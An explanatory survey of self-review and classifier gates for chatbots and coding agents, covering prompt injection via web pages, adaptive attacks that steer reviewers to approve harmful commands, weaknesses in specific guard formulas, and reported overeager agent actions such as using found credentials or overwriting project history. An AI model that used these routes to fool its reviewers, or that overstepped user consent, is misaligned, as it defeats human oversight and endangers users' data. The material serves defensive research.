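# Self-review as a safety gate for language models under adaptive attack

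## What a safety gate must do

In post-hoc self-review, a language model, or another running copy of it, checks an answer the model has written or an action it has proposed. The surrounding software releases the answer or carries out the action only if the check finds nothing wrong. This requires no new training, only a second call to a model already in use. The method is now used in agents as well as chatbots. Agents are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. According to *Tether* (2026), many production systems have a second language model review an agent's proposed commands before they run, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes automated review as the standard setting for a widely used coding agent.

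People disagree about how useful a safety gate is when someone is actively trying to defeat it. Some researchers think a model can check itself well enough. Others think a separate reviewer lowers risk but guarantees nothing, and a stricter group accepts only limits that ordinary software enforces from outside the model. The dispute is hard to follow without fixed terms, partly because papers use words like "classifier" and "injection" to mean different things.

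### Before the output takes effect

The generator is the model that writes the answer or proposes the action. The reviewer is whatever decides if that output may go ahead. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this arrangement for chatbots. Before the user sees the generator's response, software pastes it into a fixed template with a question about whether the text is harmful, and a filter model answers yes or no.

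Suppose a user asks a coding agent to summarise a web page that an attacker partly wrote. The agent reads the page, including the attacker's text, and then proposes a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system) that would copy a file of passwords from the user's machine to the attacker's server. A reviewer has to decide whether the command runs.

A check is a gate if the reviewer decides before the command runs, and an audit if it reads a log of the session an hour later, after the passwords have been sent out. Audits are useful, but in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that reliably recording a break-in works poorly as a substitute for preventing one on computers, because a clever intruder can undo the traces. They contrasted this with a flimsy filing cabinet secured by an unbreakable padlock, where a thief can get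 the papers but leaves visible damage. A check can be both a gate and an audit when a chatbot displays its words as it produces them and a reviewer reads along behind. It is then a gate for the words still to come and an audit for those already on the screen.

A shell command is hard to judge in advance because its text does not always show which files it will touch. *Tether* points out that running the command to observe its effects may leak data before the monitor can block the command.

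### Who does the reviewing

Developers set up the reviewer in four main ways, and published results for one of them do not automatically carry over to another.

The simplest way to do self-review is to continue the same conversation and ask the agent whether its own command is safe. The agent has just read the web page, so everything the attacker wrote is still in its context.

Alternatively, the developer can start a fresh instance of the same model, as Phute and colleagues' design allows. The weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behavior) are identical, but the new conversation contains only what the developer puts there, which could be the command alone, the command plus the user's request, or the entire session, including the web page. A fresh instance that receives the entire session still reads the attacker's text. Even one that receives only the command reads something the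 agent wrote under the attacker's influence.

A different general-purpose model can review the text instead, in the hope that it will fail on different inputs. The last option is a classifier trained only to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, such as Meta's Llama Guard. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) contrasts such classifiers with general-purpose models that are asked a question about the text.

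Only the same-conversation and fresh-instance setups are self-review in the strict sense. All four are output filters, meaning components that block or pass generated output. Product names don't reliably show which setup is in use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a "transcript classifier" that judges an agent's actions before they execute, but this classifier is a general-purpose model, Sonnet 4.6, with a long written prompt. In the division above, it counts as a fresh instance if the agent also runs on Sonnet 4.6, and as a different model otherwise.

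### Jailbreaks, injections and attackers who adapt

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, such as the web page case, someone else plants instructions in content the model reads, and these turn the model against the intent of its user, who is usually the victim. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this *indirect* prompt injection and also recognises a direct kind, in which the person typing tries to override the application's instructions. Here, "prompt injection" always means the indirect kind.

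NIST traces many of these attacks to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The user's request and the text of a fetched page arrive in one sequence, and nothing in the format marks the page as material to summarise rather than instructions to follow. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which database software executes a visitor's input as a command. This is a concern for anyone who plans to use a language model as the reviewer, since the reviewer receives its input the same way.

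Researchers often test a defense on a fixed collection of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker knows the defense, observes its responses and changes the attack accordingly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe this as a loop in which the attacker tries candidate inputs, uses the results to find the promising ones, and builds the next round from those. The loop can use gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human ingenuity. The researchers used it to bypass 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time.

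How fast an adaptive attack improves depends on what information the attacker gets back from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which apply to a reviewer as follows.

- With full access to the weights, the attacker can calculate how changes to the input would shift the verdict, and follow that slope. Any reviewer built on a publicly downloadable model is open to this.
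- With scores only, the attacker submits inputs and sees numbers. If the reviewer's probability of "harmful" drops from 0.81 to 0.74, the command is still blocked, but the attacker has learned that the last change helped.
- With pass-or-block responses only, the attacker gets a single bit per try, and a long run of blocks gives little hint of which attempt came closest.

These levels are less separate in practice. NIST notes that attack strings developed on open models can transfer to closed ones, so an attacker who can see only whether the real reviewer passes or blocks an action may develop most of the attack on an open model. The attacker who wrote the web page gets even less feedback from a stranger's session, perhaps only whether a file arrives, but can install the same coding agent and rehearse the attack on it.

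The custom of assuming that the attacker knows the defense comes from cryptography. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, traces it to an 1883 article on military ciphers by August Kerckhoffs. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher's security must rest on the choice of key alone. The designer should treat everything else as public knowledge, but doesn't have to publish it. Claude Shannon later put the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

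There are practical reasons to apply the rule to reviewers. Saltzer and Schroeder considered secrecy unrealistic for any widely distributed system, which would include a reviewer that ships inside a popular product. Anthropic lets any user print its reviewer's default rules with one command. Hiding the prompt also may not work. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

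The analogy with a cipher fails in one way that leaves reviewers worse off. A cipher's owner can replace a leaked key in moments, but a model acting as reviewer has no obvious equivalent of a key. If an attacker finds a phrasing that reliably wins approval, the operator has to rewrite the prompt or retrain the model, without knowing how many other phrasings also work.

### Measuring a reviewer

The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs or actions that the reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it blocks. Many papers call these the false-negative and false-positive rates, and some give the true-positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate. Neither rate means much without the other. For example, in one of Phute and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 reviewed 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from GPT 3.5, with the review question placed before each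 response. Its miss rate was zero, but it also blocked 80% of the harmless responses.

False alarms matter more than their percentage suggests because harmful actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the false alarm rate is 1%, the reviewer blocks about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one it could catch. Developers under pressure from annoyed users will loosen the check, which will raise the miss rate.

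The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches their goal. Papers use both denominators, and the resulting rates can be very different. An attacker who pursues ten goals and succeeds at each on the hundredth try has a success rate of 1% per attempt and 100% per case.

A low miss rate does not by itself imply a low attack success rate. Let $g$ be the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the agent to propose the harmful command, and $m$ the reviewer's miss rate on those commands. One attempt then succeeds with probability $gm$, and if attempts are independent, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

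$$1-(1-gm)^k.$$

With $g = 0.5$ and $m = 0.02$, a single attempt works 1% of the time. A hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. These figures favor the defense because they hold $m$ fixed. In the formula, $m$ is the miss rate on this attacker's commands, but developers typically measure it on harmful commands that nobody shaped to fool the reviewer. An adaptive attacker uses the attempts to look for commands on which $m$ is high. NIST adds that detection models may have failures correlated with those of the model they monitor, in which case the reviewer is disproportionately likely to get wrong the inputs that mislead the generator. This concern is greatest for self-review, where the generator and reviewer have the same weights.

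### The reference monitor

Computer security faced a version of this problem half a century ago, when the US Air Force wanted to keep classified and unclassified information on machines shared by users with different clearances. It commissioned a study of how to do this safely. In that study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) took the threat to be a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to subvert the operating system. Commercial systems could not withstand such a user because their designers had built the controls to contain accidents and errors. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) drew the same distinction and refused to count features that only prevent mistakes as security. Similarly, a reviewer's good record of catching an agent's honest blunders, such as deleting the wrong folder, is welcome but is very weak evidence that the reviewer can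 stop the author of the web page.

Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, resources along the top, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements:

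1. Nobody subject to the mechanism can tamper with it.
2. The system invokes it always. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security machinery and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
3. It is "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and the testers can be sure that their analysis is complete.

The short names for these requirements are tamper resistance, complete mediation and verifiability. Anderson applied them to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But the operating system mostly ran with that restriction switched off, even while doing work for a user, so mediation was incomplete. The system also contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for a complete analysis, and teams hired to break in had succeeded repeatedly.

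For Anderson, a mechanism that lacks any one of the three requirements cannot count as secure. Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles that overlap with these requirements, but they offer them as warnings, so a violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to look harder. Much of the argument over self-review is about which of these views to take of a check that plainly falls short in some respect.

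### A language model in the monitor's place

When the reviewer is a language model, tamper resistance has to mean that an attacker can neither alter the check nor steer its decision. Anderson's monitor compared a request with a table, so an attacker had to alter the code or the table to change the result, and rewording the request would not help. A model reads free text, and an attacker can use that text to change its verdict without altering any file or weight. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's criteria to the defenses of current agents. It notes that a monitor that is itself a model is separate from the agent but still exposed to the data, because its input includes the text of the action it judges. In the paper's audit, safety rules written into the agent's own prompt meet none of the three criteria.

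Complete mediation requires the reviewer to examine every route to the harmful effect. In the web page case, the shell command goes to review, but the agent may also be able to write files through a different tool without review, and one of those files may run later. Li and colleagues therefore treat an external check as non-bypassable only for the path it covers. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the rule to hold during start-up, recovery and maintenance too. They also distrusted any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed in the meantime. An agent that stores "the user approved this kind of command" uses such a scheme.

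Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless there is a reason to permit it. A reviewer asked "is this command harmful?" instead permits any harmful command it fails to recognise. The developer can apply the principle by asking a stricter question, whether the user's request calls for this command. The reviewer should then block a command to send the password file, because summarising a page gives no reason to send a file anywhere. By the same principle, the command should not run if the reviewer times out or returns gibberish.

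Two more of the eight concern the system around the check. Least privilege means that each program has only the access its job requires, so an agent that summarises web pages should not be able to read passwords. Separation of privilege means that an action needs two keys, which separate parties can hold, so that no single deception is enough. Whether self-review works as a two-key system depends on how often a text that deceives the generator also deceives a second copy of the same model.

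Verifiability is the hardest of Anderson's requirements for a language model to meet. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism calls for designs small enough to inspect line by line, because ordinary use doesn't exercise improper access paths and so doesn't reveal them. Anderson thought 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. A language model has billions of weights, and no one can tell from reading them which commands it will approve. Li and colleagues assess whether an analyst can check a monitor's policy in advance, and they give only partial credit to any monitor whose correctness depends on a model.

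The remaining option is testing. The Air Force's "tiger teams" broke into computers to show where they were weak, and Anderson said the results depended heavily on who was on the team. He knew of no team that had tried and failed, but if one had, its employer could have concluded only that the system's security was unknown.

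## The case that a model can check its own output

The argument for self-review starts from how jailbreaks work. A language model writes by continuing text plausibly, and its developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. Phute and colleagues describe how these two aims conflict. If an attacker gets the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, the most plausible continuation is to keep agreeing. A reviewer doesn't face this pressure, because it receives a finished text and only has to answer yes or no.

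A fresh reviewer also doesn't read the prompt that misled the generator. An attacker may hide a request for bomb-making instructions in a page of role-play, but the reply contains the instructions without the role-play. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues give this reason for reviewing only the output.

The case depends on recognition (spotting harmful text is easier than resisting a prompt that elicits it) and on isolation (the reviewer never sees the attack). The two are separable, and several later methods rely on recognition without isolating the reviewer.

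### How much easier recognition is

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, directly measured whether models recognize harmful requests. They used 500 jailbreak prompts from ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a harmful request and hides it inside an innocent-looking task such as completing a table. Each open model answered every prompt and, separately, judged whether the request was harmful.

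| Model | Recognised the request as harmful | Answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% |

The gap is large for every model except the smallest Llama. *SDGO* (2025) reports it in almost all the models it covers and proposes closing it by using the model's own judgments as the signal for further training. If that works well, self-review will add less, since the generator will already refuse most of what the reviewer would catch.

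Ding and colleagues also looked for the gap inside the models by recording each model's internal state at the end of a prompt. They found that a simple boundary separates plainly harmful requests from harmless ones. Jailbreaks moved a harmful request toward the harmless side, and adding an instruction to judge the request moved it back. The instruction also changed which words were most influential. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the overlap between the 15 most influential words and the original harmful request rose from 0.16 to 0.33.

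There is some sign that a model can recognize harmful output even while writing it. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a test that interrupts a reply, adds the words "Note that this is", and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". This likelihood differed so little between harmful and harmless replies that the method needs some extra training to be useful.

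All 500 prompts in the table above were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%. Recognition wasn't always better than safe handling, since Llama 3.1 8B safely handled 12.6% of the prompts without flagging them as harmful. The models also judged requests, whereas a post-hoc reviewer judges replies.

### LLM Self Defense

In 2023, Phute and colleagues tested whether language models could recognize harmful replies. They modified prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, until GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied. Llama 2 complied when the prompt supplied an agreeable opening for its reply, and GPT-3.5 when the prompt was hypothetical or fictional. The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each model, choosing Llama 2's harmful ones by hand. Each model then judged whether its own replies and the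 other's were harmful, with the question placed either before or after the reply.

| Reviewer | Generator | Miss rate, question before | Miss rate, question after | False alarm rate, question before | False alarm rate, question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 4% | 2% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 38% |

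The position of the question hardly changed the miss rates, but Llama 2 raised far more false alarms when the question came first, flagging even a reply about how to open a spreadsheet. The researchers attribute this to the question priming the model to look for harm before it has read anything.

Llama 2 also sometimes gave answers other than the two permitted, so the researchers sorted the verdicts by hand, which nobody does for a deployed gate.

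Phute and colleagues concluded that self-review reduces the attack success rate to "virtually 0", but 50 harmful replies per model are weak evidence for that claim. A 2% miss rate is one reply, and even zero misses is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 6%. The choice of attacks is a bigger problem. The researchers tried to reproduce a gradient-based attack, which uses a model's weights to search for a string that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. Their search never converged, and they didn't test any attacker who targeted the reviewer.

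Ding and colleagues later tested the method against seven newer jailbreak techniques and found a weaker effect. As in the earlier tests, none of the attacks targeted the reviewer. The average attack success rate fell from 74% to 25% on Gemma 2 9B, from 67% to 29% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 57% to 7% on Llama 3.1 8B. One attack, which disguises the request as a programming task, still succeeded 86% of the time on Gemma 2. These figures probably overstate the harm, because Ding and colleagues count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

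Ding and colleagues also found that self-review made the models less useful. With it switched on, GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, dropped from 90% to 74%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 75% to 59%. They suspect that the reviewer was blocking harmless answers.

*SoK* (2026) reports results for a self-evaluation defense on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5-mini and human checkers judging whether each attack worked. Across nine attacks, the average success rate was 17.8%. Three attacks never succeeded, and the most effective succeeded 44% of the time. Self-evaluation was the slowest defense in the comparison. Instead adding a reminder to behave responsibly around the user's request lowered the average to 6.4%, but the model then refused 22% of harmless requests, compared with 5.2% under self-evaluation.

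### Attacking the generator and reviewer together

Brown and colleagues got the gradient-based attack to work, then examined what happens when the attacker also targets the reviewer. They assumed an attacker who can send unlimited queries but cannot see the weights. In practice, they trained their attack strings on open models with access to the weights, which made their attacker stronger than the one they assumed.

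They compared three reviewers, which read only the request, only the reply, or both. The table gives attack success rates when Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, was both generator and reviewer. The last column gives the rate for the most successful of several attacks they tried.

| What the reviewer reads | No reviewer | Attack aimed at the generator only | Attack aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
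| Request | 95% | 0% | 59% |
| Reply | 95% | 0% | 67% |
| Request and reply | 95% | 3% | 49% |

The middle column is the best evidence for self-review in this literature, and its results compare well with those of specialised tools. When OpenAI's moderation service checked the same generator's replies, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. With Llama Guard 2, which read both the request and the reply, the attack succeeded 83% of the time. Meta built Llama Guard 2 on Llama 3, yet plain Llama 3 did better on the attacked text.

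Part of this success may not come from recognising harm. Brown and colleagues also attached an attack string to 100 harmless requests, and Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna blocked all of them. A reviewer that reads the request may therefore be reacting to the gibberish. The reply contains no such string, so the second row is better evidence that the models recognise harm.

Isolation failed when the attack also targeted the reviewer. The attacker got the generator to include text aimed at the reviewer in its reply, and the attack succeeded 67% of the time with or without the reviewer. The success rate fell from 95% to 67% only because the generator is harder to jailbreak when the prompt must also make it include that text. With Llama 2 in both roles, one pair of attack strings succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary attack with no reviewer.

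GPT-4 was much harder to attack when it reviewed both the request and the reply, with an attack success rate of 10% in the worst case, but the researchers couldn't train their attacks against it because they didn't have its weights. They conclude only that adding a reviewer never made the system easier to attack. They write that their attacks "are not the strongest possible" and were meant as a baseline.

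### From checking the reply to checking the request

Reviewing a finished reply is slow because the user waits for the whole reply and then for the verdict. Three later methods judge the user's request instead. They are not strictly post-hoc self-review, but they depend on the same claim about recognition. The judging model also has to read the attack, so it is no longer isolated from it.

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu et al., 2024) runs two instances of a model side by side. One answers the user's request while the other examines the request, and the software holds back the answer until the second instance reports no problem. In three of the four set-ups tested, the check added no delay to over 95% of ordinary requests.

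Wang and colleagues tested ten kinds of jailbreak, assuming an attacker who can send any prompt and read the replies. With GPT-4 as both the model under attack and the checker, the average attack success rate fell from about 32% to 5%. The share of ordinary requests that got an answer also fell, from 97.3% to 94.6%.

The results for GPT-3.5 fit less well with the claim that models recognise jailbreaks more easily than they resist them. When Wang and colleagues asked it to pick out any part of the request that broke its safety policies, it was worse at flagging jailbreaks than at refusing them for nine of the ten attacks, and no better for the tenth. It did better when they asked it to summarise the user's intent and then judge the summary, a prompt that cut the average attack success rate from 66% to 24%. So recognising a jailbreak is sometimes easier than resisting it, depending on the model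 and on how the developer words the question.

Ding and colleagues' own defense, SAGE, uses a single instance of the model. Fixed instructions tell it to look for harmful content in the request, check for any hidden inside an innocent task, and then refuse or answer. Against the seven jailbreaks, average attack success fell to 5% on Gemma 2 and 1% on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with little loss on ordinary benchmarks. When the researchers removed the part that tells the model what to do with its judgment, the success rate of two of the hardest attacks on Gemma 2 rose from 0% to 87%. GPT-4o rated many of those answers as harmless, so the true effect is smaller, but a model does seem able to detect harm and answer anyway. A separate gate avoids this problem because ordinary software acts on the verdict. Ding and colleagues tested no attack designed to defeat SAGE.

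Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a grade. The model reads the request and prepares to write a number from 0 to 100 for how malicious it is. The software doesn't wait for the number. It reads the probabilities that the model assigns to all the possible numbers and takes their weighted average, $s^{+}$. A second prompt asks how *harmless* the request is, which gives $s^{-}$ in the same way. The final score is

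$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - s^{-}),$$

and the software blocks the request if $s$ is above 50. (It also discards the least likely numbers before averaging.) The average carries more information than a single word. A model that is almost evenly split between "safe" and "unsafe" must still write one of them, while its score will sit near the middle.

On Llama 3 8B, SelfGrader missed 2.5% of jailbreak prompts on average over six attacks. The generator refused most of the prompts SelfGrader missed, so the attack success rate was 0.11%, down from 10% with no defense. SelfGrader wrongly flagged an average of 1.9% of prompts across four sets of harmless prompts. On Vicuna-13B, it missed 18.5% of jailbreak prompts, and 55% of those written by hand.

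The method also depends heavily on the examples of low and high grades in its prompt. Without them, the miss rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 2.5% to 70%. A developer therefore cannot count on a request for a grade alone to elicit whatever awareness of harm the model has.

### Tests aimed at the guard

In a test that was missing in 2023, Wang and colleagues used a gradient-based attack against the LLM Self Defense reviewer alone, and the reviewer answered "not harmful" 99% of the time. A reinforcement learning attack that doesn't need the weights succeeded 82% of the time. Llama Guard did about as badly, at 100% and 74%. The test is harsher than real use, where an attacker has to make the generator output the text before a reviewer of replies will see it. Brown and colleagues showed with Vicuna that this is possible.

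Their own guards did far better, at 8–9% and 0%. These were copies of Llama 2 trained further on GPT-4's verdicts about a large collection of red-team prompts, so they are dedicated classifiers rather than a model checking itself. In another test, with Llama 2 as the generator, the attacker put separate attacks on the generator and the guard into one prompt. The attack succeeded 19% of the time on average against the guard that looks for harmful passages, and 2% against the guard that summarises intent.

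The second figure may overstate how well the defense works. The attack tried to make the intent guard state the harmful goal accurately and then declare that there was no problem. A real attacker would presumably prefer an innocent summary followed by the same verdict, which seems easier to get a model to write.

Zhang and colleagues' tests have a similar weakness. They first used three automated attacks that rewrite the prompt using feedback from both the generator and the guard. SelfGrader held the average attack success rate to 2.7%, compared with 51% for the undefended model, although one of the attacks got 20% of its prompts past the guard. They then searched for a string that would steer the guard itself toward approval, and reported a success rate of zero.

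That zero is weak evidence that SelfGrader is robust. The search aimed to make the guard write "0", which means safe when the guard is asked how malicious a request is, but dangerous when it is asked how harmless the request is. A string that pushed both grades to 0 would bring the combined score to 50, right on the threshold. An attacker who knew the formula would try to push the two grades in opposite directions. The search also failed against much weaker guards. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks with the string attached and 56% without it.

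### What a developer can take from this

The evidence supports using self-review to detect jailbreaks of a chatbot. Self-review stops a substantial share of jailbreaks that attackers wrote to fool the generator, needs no training, and can have a low false alarm rate with a well-chosen prompt and a capable model. Many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot reuse prompts they found elsewhere, so a check that stops most of those prompts is useful.

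The evidence applies less readily to agents. In these experiments, the harm was mostly visible in the text, as with bomb-making instructions. A command that copies a file to a server looks the same whether the user wants a backup or an attacker wants the passwords, so the reviewer has to know what the user asked for. Zhang and colleagues included 300 prompt injections, but the undefended model fell for only 1.3% of them, which left little for a guard to prevent.

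The case also assumes that the attacker does not target the reviewer. Phute and colleagues never tested this assumption. When Brown and colleagues let the attacker target the reviewer, Vicuna's review of its own replies became useless. The better results since then come from specially trained guards or from poorly targeted attacks. A developer who wants to use self-review against adaptive attackers would need evidence from tests in which the attacker had studied the reviewer and optimised against its actual decision rule.

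## The case for a separate reviewer that lowers risk without guaranteeing safety

The companies that build reviewers into coding agents argue that a reviewer is worth having even if it misses some attacks. Without one, a developer can either approve each command by hand or switch approval off, and the companies think both go badly in practice. Their argument therefore depends on whether the reviewer lets through fewer dangerous commands than the developer would.

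### How people handle permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its August figure was 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they look harder at the plans. However, people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, and the high approval rate for prompts could mean that most commands are safe.

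Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and Anthropic considers many of those rules equivalent to approving any command. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex, the company's coding agent, run any command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

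According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often mid-task. This kind of supervision only works if the user notices the agent drifting, which gets harder as commands grow longer and several agents run at once.

Developers can instead confine the agent to a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. Anthropic calls this safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

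### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on 24 March. Anthropic made it available to all users on 10 July and made it the default on individual and team plans in August. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, if the software is up to date.

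In the earlier example, an agent summarises a web page containing an attacker's text. Before the agent reads the page, a probe scans it for attempts to take over the agent. If the probe finds one, it adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should stick to what the user asked for. The probe doesn't remove anything, so the agent still reads the attacker's words.

The agent then proposes an action, and the software assigns it to one of three tiers:

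1. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do actions that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the developer can inspect and undo them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web fetches and edits outside the project.

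The command that copies the password file therefore reaches the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results that tools returned. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't argue for its own command, and removes the tool results because an attacker's text enters through them. In this case the classifier receives only the request for a summary and the command that sends passwords to an unknown server, without the web page.

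Hiding the agent's prose and tool results from the classifier sometimes removes evidence it needs. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including the prose and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching unauthorised actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

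By default, the classifier trusts only the user's current code repository, and it has more than twenty blocking rules and a short list of exceptions. It treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of them. This is close to fail-safe defaults, although the classifier still starts from a list of things to block.

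The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. The first is a fast filter that answers with a single word and is told to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, it runs; otherwise, the same model reads the same input again and reasons through the case before deciding. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

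When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. The agent can therefore usually continue its work after a false alarm with one retry.

Agents can also delegate tasks to sub-agents. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so any task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the main agent delegates it. The classifier also checks the sub-agent's full history when it returns, in case something the sub-agent read has compromised it, but by then the classifier can only attach a warning.

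### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent understood the goal but went further than the user would have approved, for example by using a credential it happened to find. It also generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

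| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only release actions that the fast filter has flagged. Let $f_1$ and $m_1$ be the fast filter's false alarm and miss rates. Let $f_2$ be the share of its false alarms that the slower stage upholds, and $m_2$ the share of its correct catches that the slower stage wrongly releases. The rates for the whole system are then

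$$f = f_1 f_2, \qquad m = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2.$$

From the table, $f_2 \approx 0.05$ and, for overeager actions, $m_2 \approx 0.11$. So the slower stage clears 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the fast filter had caught. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses in return for far fewer interruptions, since an 8.5% false alarm rate would probably have led users to switch the checks off again.

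The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 cases, and they aren't a random sample. An action entered the set if an employee refused it or if someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

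The limit on repeated blocks matters because a hijacked agent can try again. If each attempt to leak data had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 16% over three attempts and 69% over twenty.

Anthropic considers auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, a large improvement for someone who has switched all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every command. Anthropic advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

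### Harder tests by outside researchers

Later tests by outside researchers produced worse figures, mainly because they used harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, stress-tested auto mode in April with requests that left the target or scope of the action ambiguous. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports a miss rate as high as 81% in external testing, partly because 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier. The classifier's failures on real Anthropic sessions also involved ambiguous consent, so it should do badly on a test made up of such cases. The result doesn't contradict the 17%, but it means the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users express themselves.

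In October, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode in the official Claude Code program for *Shall We Approve?*, but with other companies' models as the agent and the classifier. Their results are therefore better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic sells. Of 682 tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil a request causes harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. The share completed safely was also lower with auto mode, at 44.0% compared with 57.4%. The runs without approval used a different agent program, so these differences can't be attributed to the reviewer alone.

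Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of them with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. The command matches the user's request exactly, and its text contains no sign of the harm.

Their own system, Caper, gives the reviewer better evidence. It runs each command in a container with no network access, records which files and connections the command touched, and shows a short report to a reviewing model. If the model flags a problem, Caper restores the earlier state. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper in Claude Code, using the same models, reduced harm to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and 6.9% on the second.

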